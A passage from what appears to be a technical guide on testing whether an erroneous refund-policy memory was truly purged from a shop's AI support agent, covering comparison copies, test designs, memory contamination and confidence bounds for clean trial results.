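The shop's operator needs three copies of the support agent: one with the purged memory, one that never saw N1, and one with the unpurged memory. The unpurged copy shows whether the test questions can detect the error. If it passes every test, a clean result from the purged copy is no evidence that the purge worked. Saleh and colleagues point out that their paired design lacks an unpurged copy, so it can't show how much of the recoverable content a deletion removed.

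The operator can build the twin's memory from clean sources, leaving out customer messages that repeat the 90-day promise. If the purge used the same procedure, the two memories could contain the same mistakes, so the operator should check the results against the shop's written policy instead.

All three agents then get the same tests:

| Test | Example | Good result |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | "How long do I have to return something?" | 30 days |
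| Indirect question | "I ordered on 1 March. Can I send it back on 20 May?" | No |
| Dependent value | "What is the last refund date for my order of 1 March?" | 31 March |
| Outdated assumption | "You gave me 90 days. Does that still apply?" | The agent corrects the figure and acknowledges the mistake |
| Choice of action | An angry customer asks for a refund on day 45 | The agent approves it no more often than its twin |
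| Sound memory | The customer's contact preference (N2) and the approval rule (N3) | Email, and a manager's approval for large orders |
| New information | The shop introduces a 60-day window for holiday orders | The agent uses it for those orders |

The main test for R is which action the agent chooses. The agent should have several realistic options, such as approving the refund, declining it or referring the customer to a supervisor. The last row tests whether the purge has left behind a filter that also blocks genuine changes to the refund policy.

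An agent can answer correctly by using the policy tool even if its memory still contains the error. The operator should therefore repeat some of the questions with the tool switched off, much as Raeesi and Roed switched off a database to find out where a model's answers came from. The operator should leave the tool on when testing which action the agent chooses, because that test is meant to show how the agent behaves in normal use.

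The tests can also change the memory. In HEAMS, the agent stored earlier questions and answers, which could affect its later answers. A customer's question about 90 days could likewise end up in the support agent's next summary. The operator should run each test on a fresh copy of the store and discard the copy afterwards.

One set of copies should stay in use longer. The operator can run some ordinary conversations on them, let the nightly job write its summary, and repeat the tests in a new session with an empty conversation. This would reveal an error the agent had written back from an overlooked entry. A clean result on the first day isn't enough, because about a quarter of the rollback repairs that initially succeeded with GPT-4o failed when a fresh agent reused the repaired memory. Few researchers test whether purged content returns over time, and Xu and colleagues note in their unlearning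 survey that an existing audit of leftover memory doesn't check for it.

These tests cover only the refund error. To look for mistakes that nobody has noticed, the operator can give the purged agent and its twin a random sample of ordinary customer questions on all subjects and read the answers that differ. The wrong delivery fee should show up this way.

The two agents don't have to be identical. In *Can an AI Assistant Really Forget?*, Ramesh (2026) removed individual exchanges from a memory added to Google's Gemma 3 models. The models then revealed fewer deleted answers than when they were only told to forget. But an attacker could still distinguish the edited memory from one that had never stored the exchange, probably because the exchange had influenced other parts of the memory. For the refund error, the operator can ignore differences that don't change what the agent tells customers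 or how it treats them.

The shop can also rehearse a purge before anything goes wrong. It can plant a false refund note in one test copy and a neutral note in another, run both for a few days, and then purge the false note. The operator can compare the purged copy with a matching one that never held the false note, and knows exactly when the error entered.

### How many clean trials are enough

Suppose the purged agent gives no wrong answers in n trials. If its real failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the probability of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which that probability falls to 5%:

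(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n.

After 100 clean trials, the failure rate could still be as high as 3%. If the shop gets 200 refund questions a day, that would mean up to six wrong answers daily. Lowering this upper limit to 1% takes 300 clean trials. A single failure in 100 trials raises it to about 4.7%, but the operator can then check the log to see which memories were in the prompt.

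The same rule applies to published results of zero leaks. In the six-question test by Yao and colleagues, replay produced no leaks in 30 episodes per collection, so the true leak rate in each could still be as high as about 10%. Their main test had no leaks in 280 episodes, which lowers the upper bound to about 1%, but only for that one task.

The trials also have to be independent. Asking the same question 100 times mostly repeats the same memory search. If the operator asks ten different questions ten times each, the effective number of trials may be close to ten, and the upper bound would be about 26%. It's better to vary the wording, customer, product and order date in every trial. Even then, the bound applies only to the kinds of questions in the test.

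For the choice of action, the twin's failure rate may not be zero, so the operator has to compare two rates. Suppose the purged agent approves a late refund in 12 of 100 trials and the twin in 8 of 100. The difference is 4 percentage points, and its standard error is

√(0.12 × 0.88 / 100 + 0.08 × 0.92 / 100) ≈ 0.042.

The 95% confidence interval runs from about −4 to +12 points, so R might have no influence left or quite a lot. With 1,000 trials of each agent and the same rates, the interval would be roughly 1 to 7 points, which would show that some influence remains.

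Agents may still behave differently when the measured difference between them isn't statistically significant. In the preference test, avoidance was 35% after the researchers had deleted the brand name everywhere, compared with 32% for the never-exposed agent. Each rate comes from only 60 choices. If those choices are treated as independent, the data are still compatible with a remaining influence of up to about 20 percentage points.

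The operator should decide in advance how large a difference is acceptable and run enough trials to rule out anything larger. If both agents approved late refunds 8% of the time, the operator would need about 230 trials of each to rule out an increase of five percentage points.
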